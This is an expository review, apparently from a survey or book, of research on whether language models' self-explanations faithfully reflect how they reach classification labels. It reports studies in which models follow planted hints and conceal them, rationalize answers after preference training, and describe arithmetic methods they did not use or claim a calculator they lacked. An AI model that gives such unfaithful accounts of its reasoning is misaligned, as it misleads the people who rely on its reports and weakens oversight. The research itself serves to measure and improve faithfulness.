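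Later training favours answers that people like. *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (2025) cites one study in which LLM explanations received higher quality ratings than those of crowdworkers, and another in which they misled users when the model was wrong. It suggests that training on user preferences is the likely cause. Researchers' quality scores can also reward explanations that people like. In *Can LLM-Generated Textual Explanations Enhance Model Classification Performance?*, Dhaini, Vladika and colleagues (2025) scored explanations on their similarity to human-written ones and on clarity, coherence and structure. These measures concern plausibility, so an explanation could do well on all of them even if it had nothing to do with what produced the label.

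The question "Why did you write seven?" shows how little a smooth justification requires. Here are two invented ones for rival labels:

- *Pressing for reasoning:* "The teacher does not simply accept the answer but asks the student to explain the thinking behind it. The word 'why' invites the student to justify the choice of seven."
- *Pressing for accuracy:* "The teacher draws attention to a specific number and prompts the student to look at it again. The focus on 'seven' asks the student to make sure that the mathematical contribution is correct."

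Both justifications use the codebook's vocabulary and quote a word from the question, but neither includes what the student had been asked to do, which would settle the matter. In the earlier example with three possible labels, a program that samples would return "pressing for accuracy" in 24% of runs and "pressing for reasoning" in 36%. A teacher could get either justification depending on a random draw, with no sign of the draw in the text.

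In *EVADE* (2025), a study of label errors in a task about whether one sentence follows from another, LLMs wrote explanations supporting several different labels for the same item. The researchers removed by hand the explanations that gave no substantive reason for any label. Ambiguous items can deserve more than one label, so supporting several is not necessarily a fault. But because a model can argue for several labels, a good argument for one is weak evidence about why the model chose it.

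### Planting a known cause

Reading a justification isn't enough to tell whether it is faithful, so researchers have run experiments in which they have strong evidence of what caused an answer. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint very likely caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the model's explanation mentions it.

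Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts one of their experiments, in which the correct answer to every example in the prompt came first. Models then tended to choose the first answer on new questions. When asked to explain their choices, they generally gave other reasons and didn't mention the pattern.

In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues applied the test to reasoning models by adding six kinds of hint to questions from two exam-style benchmarks, MMLU and GPQA, as Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Training that rewarded correct outcomes raised these rates only modestly before they levelled off. Models that learned in training to exploit hints for reward admitted doing so less than 2% of the time.

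Young repeated the test on 12 reasoning models with publicly available weights, using 498 questions and the same six kinds of hint. One kind only reordered the options and rarely changed an answer. The other five led models to switch to the planted answer 10,276 times, and the models' reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases.

| What the hint told the model | Share of switched answers whose reasoning acknowledged it |
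|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata lists this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer through unauthorized access | 79.4% |

Acknowledgement rates varied as much between models as between hints, from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained little of the difference. DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8%, almost twice the rate Chen and colleagues had found. Young attributes the gap to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. The rate also depends on how the reasoning is judged. A second method gave an overall rate of 82.6% for the same cases, instead of 69.7%. These percentages are useful for comparing hints or models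 within one study, but they don't measure how often self-explanations are faithful in general.

The most relevant result for a teacher may be that signs of the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final replies, according to a rough keyword count. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Someone who sees only the label and the short explanation can therefore miss a cause that the model wrote in its reasoning.

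More recent models still fail the test. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (Dhoot, Hao and Roe, 2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, using only questions that each model could usually answer correctly. A wrong answer was planted in the metadata as a hint. All 11 models chose that answer more often with the hint than without it, often without disclosing its influence. GPT-5.5 chose the planted answer without disclosing the hint's influence at a rate 38 percentage points above the rate at which it chose that answer with no hint. For GPT-OSS-120B, the difference was only 3 points.

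Following a hint and concealing it were separate tendencies. Gemini 3 Flash followed the hint most often but concealed it at about the average rate, while GPT-5.5 followed it only moderately often but had the highest rate of concealment. A classifier that rarely follows irrelevant cues may therefore still give misleading explanations when it does.

Dhoot and colleagues also traced the behaviour through the training of OLMo-3, a model whose developers publish its intermediate versions. After training on example responses, the model followed the hint in 19% of runs and concealed it in 43% of those, after a correction for chance. It often worked out the right answer, identified the conflict with the metadata, and wrote that it would go with the metadata. After the next stage, which trained it to favour better responses over worse ones, it followed the hint in 15% of runs, but concealment rose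 to 57%, and it tended to build an argument that arrived at the planted answer. These results come from one model family, so they give only limited support to the idea that preference training encourages rationalization.

### From planted hints to ordinary cues

A planted hint differs from most cues that affect a classifier because it comes from outside the material, it points to a wrong answer, and the model could name it in a few words. The word "why" in a teacher's question is a more typical cue. It belongs to the text, usually points to the right label, and is part of a good reason for choosing that label. A model that reports using an answer key may still fail to report that it labels nearly every "why" question the same way.

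*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tests cues that are somewhat closer to ordinary ones. The researchers asked 15 models questions on which people disagree, using prompts that either stated the user's leaning or included material, such as emails or browsing history, from which the model could infer it. For answers that matched the user's leaning, all 15 models were less likely to state in their reasoning that they had decided to tailor the answer when the leaning was implied than when it was stated. The implied cues were also a little harder to read, but in the 11 models with clarity ratings, a gap of 13 to 14 percentage points remained after the researchers adjusted for this. If the pattern extends to classification, models will be worse at reporting the cues in a lesson transcript than the planted-hint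 results suggest.

A test can also stop working because models no longer respond to its cue. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, gave 100 medical exam questions to GPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with three examples whose correct answer was always B. When B was the wrong answer to the new question, the models chose it only 1% or 2% of the time. The examples had almost no influence on the answers, so the result can't show whether the explanations would have mentioned such an influence.

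When told plainly that a particular wrong option was correct, the same models chose it in 74% to 85% of cases. Claude acknowledged the hint in its explanations about half the time, and the other two almost never did. A model's resistance to one cue is thus weak evidence of how it will explain the effect of another. Afolabi and colleagues searched the explanations for set phrases, so they may have missed some subtle acknowledgements.

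Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, question whether leaving out a hint makes an explanation unfaithful. Any short account of a large calculation must leave things out, so the explanation may be incomplete but still true. They tested this on small models of 3 to 8 billion weights by sampling many explanations for each question. When the hint came from a "Stanford professor", the chance that at least one of 16 explanations mentioned it rose to nearly 90% for one model but stayed below 50% for the other two. Sampling more explanations hardly raised this chance when the hint was in metadata or a visual mark.

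They also took reasoning that didn't mention a hint and replaced it with three dots. This changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings, and 60% in one, so the reasoning had contributed to those answers even though it left out the hint. Further tests showed that a hint can influence an answer partly through reasoning that never mentions it, much as the word "why" might lead a model to write about a student's thinking.

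This is a fair objection to calling all such reasoning decoration, but it is less helpful to someone using a classifier, who normally sees one explanation instead of 16. If the word "why" determined the label and the explanation omits it, the teacher will be wrong about what would change the label, whether we call the explanation incomplete or unfaithful.

### Checking an explanation from the inside

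Planted-cue tests infer the cause of an answer from the model's behaviour. In 2025, Anthropic researchers compared Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of how it solved 36 + 59 with measurements of its internal activity (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, published on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread).

The researchers traced how internal features, patterns of activity that each respond to a recognizable property, contributed to the answer. They found two main parallel paths. One estimated the size of the sum, combining "near 36" and "near 60" into "near 92". The other worked out the last digit, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together these gave 95.

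After the model answered an addition problem in one word, the researchers asked how it got the answer. It described the method taught in school, which is to add the ones, carry the 1, and add the tens. When the researchers traced the answer in this longer conversation, they found the same set of features as before. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people had written, but had to learn to do arithmetic internally without such a guide.

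The model's explanation is arithmetically correct, since carrying the 1 does give 95, and it would convince a teacher. The example is label-first, so the model gave its answer before it explained its method.

Reasoning written before the answer matched the model's internal computation in one of the researchers' other examples but not in two more. When Claude 3.5 Haiku needed the square root of 0.64, the internal trace showed that it worked from the square root of 64, as it had written. The other two examples required the cosine of 23,423, which the model could not compute. In one, it wrote that it had used a calculator, though it had none. In the other, the user suggested that the final answer was 4. Because the last step was to multiply the cosine by 5, the model worked backwards from 4 and wrote 0.8 for the cosine. When the user's suggestion changed, the reasoning changed to match it. In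 the square-root problem, the model reached the correct result whatever the user suggested.

The researchers supported their tracing by intervening in the model. In a different task that relied on the same addition feature, replacing "6 + 9" with "9 + 9" changed the last digit of the model's prediction from 5 to 8, as expected. But their tools capture only part of the computation even for short prompts, and they chose examples where the tools had worked well. The evidence that the model used the two paths is therefore stronger than the evidence that it did no carrying. Claude 3.5 Haiku is also an old model, and a sum is much simpler than a judgement about classroom talk. The example shows that a model can fluently and correctly describe a method other than the one it used, but not how often this happens with labels.

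*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) argues that this mismatch matters less than it seems, because someone who asks "why did you say that?" usually wants reasons that make the answer sensible, and people can't observe the workings of their own brains either. This is a good reply to a teacher who wants to know whether a label is defensible, but it doesn't help one who wants to know why the classifier keeps mislabelling a certain kind of question, since that depends on how the classifier chooses its labels.

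### How far the comparison with people goes

Psychologists use the word confabulation for sincere explanations that don't match the real causes of what a person did. In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often have no direct access to the processes behind their judgements. As *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) summarizes their view, people may instead rely on the context and on general beliefs about how such decisions are made. In one study they described, shoppers compared identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair furthest to the right, but none of them gave its position as a reason. Turpin and colleagues found a similar pattern in models, which tended to choose the first answer in a list but didn't mention its position in their explanations.

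In "choice blindness" experiments, which closely parallel label-first explanation, researchers secretly swap the option a person chose for another and ask why they chose it. A 2006 analysis found few systematic differences between the reasons people gave for their real choices and for the swapped ones. A model given someone else's label will likewise explain it as its own.

The comparison between people and models is weaker for what they can report accurately. According to later work on people, they can often say what information they paid attention to, even if they can't say why it led to their decision. A human coder, for example, might reliably remember looking at the student's previous line. The evidence that models have any such inside knowledge is mixed. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models can sometimes answer questions about their internal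 states correctly, but warns that they may also make up such claims because they learned from text in which people describe their own thoughts. *Agentic Large Language Models* cites a study in which models judged whether sentences were grammatical, and a model's judgements matched its own internal probabilities no better than they matched those of other models.

Models can sometimes state rules they learned in training, including classification rules, and *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) notes that training can improve this ability. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) discusses an experiment in which researchers used extra training to give models random preferences, then asked the models how heavily they weighed each factor. Models without this extra training could not guess the weights, so the trained models' accurate reports did not come from common sense. But the training may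 also have stored a fact about the preferences, which the models then recalled without observing any decision. Either way, an accurate report would be useful to someone who wants to know a classifier's implicit criterion, if the report predicts the classifier's later labels.

A human coder who says that a question counts because it asks for the student's thinking has some reason to apply the same rule to the next question, and a colleague can object if the coder doesn't. An LLM classifier, however, often receives the next question in a fresh prompt that doesn't include its earlier explanation, so that explanation can't influence the new label.

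## Whether self-explanations predict what the classifier will do

An explanation may be a good guide to a classifier's later labels even if it is never given back to the classifier. If a model labels "Why did you write seven?" as pressing for reasoning and explains that the teacher wants the student's thinking, a teacher who reads this will expect the same label for "How did you know?" and a different one for "What is 6 times 6?" Anyone with access to the classifier can check by submitting those questions. Unlike experiments with planted hints, this check doesn't depend on knowing what caused an answer and only requires more inputs.

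Some researchers ask the model to edit the input so that the model's label changes. Others ask an observer to read the model's explanation and predict how the model will label a related input. Models are poor at finding the smallest edit that would change their label, but their explanations help observers predict labels somewhat better.

### Asking the model to change its own label

In a counterfactual self-explanation, the model edits the input so that, by its own account, the label should change. For example, it might change "Why did you write seven?" to "What number did you write?" and say that it would label the new version "pressing for accuracy". The researchers then give the edited text to the same model in a fresh session and check which label it assigns. They use a fresh session because the original one contains the earlier label and the request for a different one, which could influence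 the label it assigns.

An edit is valid if it changes the label, and minimal if no smaller edit would have changed it. Replacing the question with "Open your books at page 12" would probably be valid, but it wouldn't show a teacher what mattered in the original. The teacher would learn much more if changing only "why" to "where" changed the label. A valid, minimal edit moves the text just across the decision boundary, so a model that can produce one on request can locate its boundary.

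In ordinary text, it is hard to check whether an edit is the smallest one that would change a model's label, because nobody can try every possible rewording. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, avoided this problem by using inputs simple enough to list in full. In their income task, a model reads a person's age and level of education and predicts whether the person earns more than $50,000. With 80 ages and 24 levels of education, there are 1,920 combinations, and the researchers asked each model about all of them. They did the same for 1,600 houses, described by floor area and numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors, and for 1,936 patients, described by age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol. From the answers, they could find each model's decision boundary and the smallest edit that would change each prediction.

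They measured the size of an edit with Gower's distance, which takes the change in each feature as a share of that feature's range and averages the shares. The excess distance is how much further the model went than it had to:

excess distance = distance to the model's edit − distance to the nearest input with the other label

Suppose a model predicts a low income for a 30-year-old, and the nearest person for whom it predicts a high income is 38 and has the same education. Ages run from 17 to 96, a range of 79 years, so the distance is (8/79 + 0) / 2 = 0.05. If the model proposes age 62 instead, the distance is (32/79 + 0) / 2 = 0.20, and the excess is 0.15.

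When the researchers simply asked for a counterfactual, the seven models' edits nearly always changed the label, with an average of 97% valid on the income task. OpenAI's o3 produced a valid edit every time on all three tasks, but its mean excess distance was 0.16 for income, 0.42 for houses and 0.50 for heart disease. When asked to change a house so that it would predict a price above $1.5 million, o3 proposed the largest house in the dataset (10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors) 46% of the time. Anyone could have guessed that such a house would count as expensive. Across all models and tasks, only 2.9% of the edits were exactly minimal.

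The researchers then asked for the smallest edit that would change the label and explained how they would measure it. Exact matches rose to 14.9%, but validity on the income task fell from 97% to 36%. Most of the edits were now too small to change the label, so a person who relied on one of them would wrongly expect a new label.

Mayne and colleagues ruled out two other explanations for the failures. The first was that a model's decision boundary shifts with the wording of the prompt, which would make the task unfair. They reworded the income prompt 50 times for one model, Llama 3.3 70B. Its labels changed only in a narrow band, and 91.4% of its invalid edits stayed invalid under every wording. The second was that models struggle to calculate distances. This could not explain the failures of the best models, since o3 correctly picked the nearest of four candidates in all 1,000 trials.

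Mayne and colleagues examined 30 samples of reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 70B. The model compared possible edits carefully, but it did not seem to try to predict its own behaviour, and it wrote about the boundary as though it belonged to some other system. Instructing it to predict its own label for each candidate raised validity on the house task only from 21.4% to 23.3%. Mayne and colleagues suggest that standard training gives models no reason to learn this skill, because it never rewards them for predicting what they would do in a separate session.

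### Larger models and ordinary text

More recently, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) tried the test on running text in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* and found much better results for large models. They used ten open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with between 1 billion and 72 billion weights. The models labelled film reviews as positive or negative and judged whether one sentence follows from another. Each model then tried to reverse its label with a minimal edit, and labelled the edited text.

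The flip rate, or share of edits that reversed the label, rose steeply with model size (rank correlation 0.87), by about 12 percentage points per doubling. On film reviews, the smallest Llama model's edits reversed its label 4% of the time and the largest model's 89%, averaged over three prompts. Mayne and colleagues had found no clear link between a model's general ability and its performance, but their smallest model had 27 billion weights.

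The large models did much better than 36% in this study, even though its prompts always asked for minimal edits. The difference probably lies in the material. Changing "dull" to "engaging" alters one word of a review but reverses its meaning, and a few such changes can move the text well past the boundary between labels. An age or a floor area can be changed in small steps, so an edit can stop just short of that boundary. Kalyvas and colleagues measured how much of the original text each edit preserved, but they say they did not establish whether a smaller edit would have worked.

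A high flip rate also requires less self-knowledge than it appears to. Someone who has never used the classifier could turn most negative reviews into positive ones, because people know roughly what a positive review looks like. Similarly, a model can change "Why did you write seven?" to "What is 6 times 6?" and correctly expect a new label, whether its implicit criterion is the word "why" or the teacher's purpose.

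Kalyvas and colleagues also tested whether asking for a rationale before the edit helps. In one version of the prompt, they asked the model to list the words that had caused its label and then change only words from that list. They compared the edits with words that human annotators had marked as evidence. Listing the words first gave the closest match with the human evidence in 15 of the 20 combinations of model and task, and it also preserved the most text in 15 of the 20. They conclude that this prompt makes the edits look more human but makes them less faithful.

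The detailed flip rates support only part of that conclusion. Compared with the plain prompt, listing words first lowered the flip rate in 9 of the 20 combinations and raised it in the other 11. It lowered the rate for the three largest Qwen models on both tasks, including a fall from 94% to 83% on film reviews for the 72-billion-parameter model. Compared with a third prompt, which kept the original labelling in the conversation, listing words first gave a lower flip rate in 13 combinations. A match with human evidence therefore does not guarantee that an edit will change the label, but listing words first did not make every model less faithful.

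### Letting an observer predict the label

Simulatability is the degree to which an explanation helps an observer, either a person or another model, predict what a model will do. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* distinguishes two ways to test this. In forward simulation, the observer sees an input and an explanation and predicts the output. Most self-explanations make this too easy because they name the label they explain. In counterfactual simulation, the observer sees the original input, its label and the explanation, and predicts the label for a changed version of the input.

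An explanation can let an observer predict a model's behavior even if it doesn't give a good reason for that behavior. *Self-CTRL* (2026) describes a hypothetical model that refuses exactly those requests that contain the word "bomb", and whose explanations state this rule. The rule would be a poor way to decide what to refuse, but an observer who read the explanation could predict every refusal.

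Prediction accuracy alone doesn't show that the explanation helped. Similar inputs often get the same label, so an observer who repeats the original label will often be right. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore compare the observer's accuracy with and without the explanation. Their measure is the normalized simulatability gain (NSG):

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

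If observers predict 70% of the labels correctly without the explanations and 79% with them, the NSG is (0.79 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 0.30, which means the explanations removed 30% of the observers' errors. A score of 1 means the observers predict every label correctly with the explanations, 0 means the explanations made no difference, and a negative score means the explanations made the predictions worse.

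A positive NSG doesn't show that the explanation gives the right rule. In the invented set of 1,000 questions, a classifier might apply the label to the 80 that start with "why" but always refer to the student's thinking in its explanations. An observer gets 920 labels right by always predicting that the label won't apply. An observer who adopts the explained rule gets 940 right, so the NSG is (0.94 − 0.92) / (1 − 0.92) = 0.25.

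The observer now predicts the labels better, but will be wrong about all 60 questions on which the two rules differ. The explanation "It starts with 'why'" would have scored 1. How far we can trust a middling score therefore depends on whether the test includes enough questions on which the rules differ.

### Results for 18 models

Mayne and colleagues measured the NSG for 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They turned seven datasets into questions with two possible answers, such as whether a patient has heart disease, whether an employee will soon leave, or which of two groups a self-driving car should spare. They took 1,000 pairs of similar inputs from each dataset. In six datasets, each pair consisted of two real records that differed in one or two features. Using real records avoided impossible cases, such as a company executive on an entry-level salary, which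 can arise when a program changes one feature at a time.

Each model answered and explained the first question in a pair, and answered the second in a separate run. Five other models then predicted the second answer. Without the explanations, they were right 64% to 75% of the time, depending on the model they were predicting. The explanations raised their accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, a normalized simulatability gain (NSG) of 11% to 37%.

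All 18 models had a positive NSG. Random variation in the models' answers explained only part of the gap between these scores and 100%. An observer who always knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer would have reached an NSG of 78%, but the actual figure was 36%.

The explanations could help with prediction even when the model was bad at the task. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, had the highest NSG, although it averaged only 53% accuracy on the datasets that have correct answers. Its explanations evidently contained information about how it decided, so a reader could have used them to anticipate its mistakes.

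Mayne and colleagues call an explanation "highly misleading" when all five predictors read it and then predict the wrong answer. Among the models for which they give figures, the rate was 15.1% for the smallest Qwen model, 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. The definition doesn't require that the predictors would have been right without the explanation, so some of these cases may just have been hard to predict.

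In one example, a self-driving car with failed brakes can carry straight on into a barrier, killing four men inside, or swerve and kill four women who are crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose to carry straight on, and explained that keeping to the current path is generally better than swerving into people. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similar explanation and made the same switch. A reader who relied on the stated principle would have expected the same choice both times, though each model answered each version only once, so chance could have played a part.

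In another case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white woman who had never married earned more than $50,000. It gave her executive job as the main reason and mentioned neither race nor marital status, but it predicted the opposite for a divorced Black woman with the same job, education and hours. Across the income task, however, explanations were more often misleading when the paired people differed in education or occupation than when they differed in race, sex or age.

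Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, used a different method and got a less reassuring result. They compared the concepts that a model's explanation implies were influential with those that actually changed its answer. They found explanations that hid the influence of social bias on a task designed to reveal it, and misleading claims about which evidence had mattered on medical questions. What a model leaves out may therefore depend on the topic, and an average over many topics can hide a serious problem with one.

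### Does the model know something about itself?

An explanation might help an observer simply because it gives sensible general knowledge about the topic. Anyone who reads that chest pain during exercise is a sign of heart disease can make a better guess about the next patient, no matter who wrote the sentence. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer. If only general knowledge matters, the substitute should be just as useful.

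| Model family | NSG with the model's own explanations | NSG with another model's explanations | Advantage of own explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 points |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 points |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 points |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 points |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 points |

A model's own explanations were better in every family. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. Part of the advantage could come from reasoning the model wrote before its explanation, but the Gemma models write no such reasoning and still had a small advantage.

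One pair of explanations provides an example of the extra information. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2's explanation focused on how recently she had joined, and Claude's on her low salary and junior position for someone of her age and education. In the changed version, she had been at the company longer and had a postgraduate degree. GPT-5.2 then predicted that she would stay, while Claude still predicted that she would leave. All five predictors got both answers right when they read the explanation from the model whose answer they were predicting, and both wrong when they read the other model's.

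But little of the benefit shown in the table depends on self-knowledge. In each family, another model's explanations provided about nine-tenths of the gain, so any capable model that knew the answer must have been able to supply much of what the predictors learned. Some of it may have been very general. When the answer stayed the same, the predictors wrongly expected a change in 17% to 39% of cases without explanations and 12% to 20% with them. Reading several reasons for an answer may persuade an observer that a small change won't overturn it, even if those were not the model's reasons.

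A good explanation is harder to interpret when the classifier has no codebook. If a classifier's explanation of "pressing for reasoning" helps a teacher predict its labels, that may be because the classifier and the teacher both use the phrase in its everyday sense. The explanation would be least likely to help where the classifier departs from that sense, and those are the labels a teacher most needs explained.

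### When people do the predicting

The predictors in that study were all language models. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) reports a similar test with both models and people as predictors. The questions were yes-or-no and required some background knowledge, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. An observer saw a question and the model's answer, and predicted the model's answer to a changed version of the question. The observer then did the same after also seeing an explanation.

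Hong and Roth used seven sets of changed questions. For three sets, LLMs wrote follow-up questions freely. The other four made specific changes, such as replacing a key term with a related one, changing "all" to "some", adding a relevant fact, or reversing an assumption. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 wrote the explanations, either as reasoning before the answer or as a justification after it.

Explanations raised the prediction accuracy of the weaker of two LLM judges by about 30 percentage points and that of the stronger one by about 15. Justifications written after the answer were slightly more useful than step-by-step reasoning. Mayne and colleagues likewise found that Qwen models' short explanations were better for prediction than the models' reasoning, which was more than five times as long.

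The explanations helped people much less. When 28 volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers, their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4% with the explanations, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale from 1 to 5.

The gain was 6 points when the changed question added a fact and 4 points when it replaced a key term. For follow-up questions written by GPT-3.5, accuracy fell by 2 points. With 100 predictions per type of question, differences this small could easily be due to chance.

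The volunteers also wrote down how they had made their predictions. The model's explanations helped when they stated a criterion that applied directly to the new question, but not when the question changed a condition they hadn't addressed. Some volunteers abandoned a correct prediction because of a persuasive detail in the explanation. One reasoned that, since the explanation had compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, the model would judge police officers to be in danger.

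The LLM judges were a poor substitute for the volunteers. On the same questions, a judge's prediction matched the person's only about 60% of the time, when random guessing would give 50%. Part of the difference in gains may come from the set-up. The volunteers had to guess every time, whereas the judges first decided whether they could infer an answer at all. The weaker judge began at 40.5% on one type of question, below what guessing would achieve. If declining to answer counted as an error, an explanation could raise a judge's score just by leading it to guess.

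These results are from a small study of an old model, and the volunteers were not experts in the subject of the questions. A teacher reading about classroom talk might use an explanation better. Still, confidence rose a lot and accuracy only a little, which is a reason not to rely on a teacher's sense that they understand the classifier.

### Tendencies and boundaries

An explanation may carry real information about a model's tendencies without locating its decision boundary, which would reconcile the evidence. In the employee example, GPT-5.2's explanation correctly indicated that a longer time at the company would count against leaving, so an observer could use it to predict a change of label. But the explanation didn't specify how many months, or how much higher a salary, would be enough to change the label, and a minimal edit requires that information.

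The two tests also require different things. A predictor in a simulatability test chooses between two labels for an input someone else selected, and gets credit for any improvement over a fairly low starting point. Even with the explanations, the predictors were wrong about roughly one answer in five for the better-scoring models. In the counterfactual test, the model has to find the right input among hundreds or thousands, and gets no credit for an edit that goes in the right direction but not far enough.

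In classroom talk, an explanation that refers to the student's thinking is likely to help a teacher predict the labels for "How did you know?" and "What is 6 times 6?", where most people would agree on the label. It doesn't help with "How did you solve it?", where the label depends on a convention. To find out how the classifier labels such questions, the teacher has to run it on them.

Different measures of faithfulness can move in opposite directions in the same family of models. Mayne and colleagues found that NSG rose during the later training of Olmo 3, but Dhoot and colleagues found that a model from that family became more likely to conceal a planted hint after preference training. A single "faithfulness score" would have hidden one of these changes. Both results can hold because an explanation can describe a model's usual criteria better while still leaving out an unusual influence.

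#### How far the results carry over to text classifiers

Most of this evidence comes from tasks that are much simpler than labeling a lesson transcript. A patient's profile lists a few separate facts, so the model can name the ones it used and researchers can change them one by one. In a lesson, the evidence for a teacher's purpose may be spread over several turns, and any rewording may change more than one thing. The classroom task also has more than two labels, and these can depend on conventions in a codebook, unlike the label "has heart disease".

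When Mayne and colleagues tested two models on short written scenarios about social stereotypes, the NSG fell to 9.4% for Qwen3-32B and 2.9% for Gemma 3 27B. The subject may explain this drop more than the format does. The average NSG was only 6.0% on the dilemmas about self-driving cars, where several small models had negative scores, compared with 42.8% for predicting diabetes. Either way, the average of about 30% is not a safe estimate for a new task that involves judgement about people.

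The score also depends on the predictor. Qwen3-32B's accuracy rose from 65.0% to 76.9% with the explanations, an NSG of 34%. Gemini 3 Flash, a stronger predictor, went from 79.4% to 84.2%, an NSG of 23%. The explanations contain less that is new to a stronger predictor. The more capable models available now might gain even less, and so might an expert teacher.

### Training models to explain themselves better

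Extra training might reward accurate self-explanation if ordinary training doesn't. But nobody has a set of explanations known to be faithful that a model could learn from, so researchers have to choose a measurable substitute. What the model learns depends on which substitute they choose.

In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) removed each word of a text in turn to find the one whose removal most lowered the probability of the model's label. They then trained the model to explain its label by naming that word, blacking it out, or replacing it with one that should change the label. An explanation passed the test if removing, blacking out or replacing the word did change the label.

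The training usually helped. For a model with 13 billion weights that classified the sentiment of short posts, the share of explanations that passed rose from 14% to 26% for naming the important word, from 11% to 20% for blacking it out, and from 30% to 60% for replacing it. Training on the correct labels alone had no such effect. Learning one style of explanation often improved the others, and learning to name the important word also helped on tasks the model had not trained on. However, when the same model judged whether one sentence follows from another, it got worse at replacing the word, and its pass rate fell from 24% to 19%.

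The pass rate can understate the share of faithful explanations. Many labels depend on several words, and removing just one won't change them. A model that correctly names the most influential word in such a text still fails the test. Even the examples that Doi and colleagues constructed for training passed only 30% to 44% of the time.

The training may also have changed the classifier itself. The 13-billion-weight model's accuracy at sorting news stories by topic fell from 82% to 60% after it learned to name important words, although Doi and colleagues report no serious loss of performance overall. If a model's labels become easier to change, more of its explanations will pass without being any more accurate. The researchers didn't test whether the new explanations helped anyone predict the model's labels.

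Chuang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *FaithLM*, improve the explanation without retraining the model. Their method can handle explanations that include facts missing from the input, where there is no word to remove. It adds a statement that contradicts the explanation and checks whether the model's answer changes:

score = model's output on the question − its output on the question with the contrary statement added

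In an example from the 2024 version of *FaithLM*, a model answers that the positive poles of two magnets can't pull each other closer, and explains that similar poles push each other away. The method then adds the opposite claim to the question, that similar poles pull each other closer. The model's answer changes from no to yes, so the explanation gets a high score. If the score is low, another LLM sees the earlier explanations with their scores and writes a new one. These steps repeat until the answer changes or the method runs out of attempts.

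Chuang and colleagues report that this consistently raised faithfulness on three datasets and produced explanations closer to human ones than other methods did. They also argue theoretically that the score is a sound estimate of faithfulness. But a new premise in the prompt may change a model's answer even if the model did not use the opposite premise before. Suppose a classifier labels "Why did you write seven?" as pressing for reasoning because of the word "why", but explains that the teacher wants the student's thinking. If the prompt then states that the teacher does not, the classifier may well change its label. The explanation would get a high score even though the teacher's purpose did not affect the original label.

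Repeatedly rewriting an explanation to raise this score could make the problem worse. The method looks for a statement whose opposite would change the model's answer, and there may be many such statements that have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. Similarity to human explanations doesn't show whether an explanation reflects that process, because it measures plausibility.

A third approach rewards accurate prediction directly. *Self-CTRL* proposes training a model to write explanations from which an outside observer can predict its behaviour. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, start with surprising behaviour in real conversations and test what causes it. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 runs, apparently because of the names "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed these "a" and "b", it made the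 mistake in only one of 30 runs. They collected many such experiments and trained models to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour shown in their own earlier answers.

The trained models became substantially better at this, including on prompts from a different source and on questions with planted hints, which the training had not included. This is encouraging because earlier gains had been narrow. For example, Karvonen and colleagues cite a method that improved results by 35 points on questions with hints but by only 2 points on benchmark questions in general. The trained models' improvement also suggests that the failure to predict edits in the 2025 boundary study was at least partly due to a lack of training.

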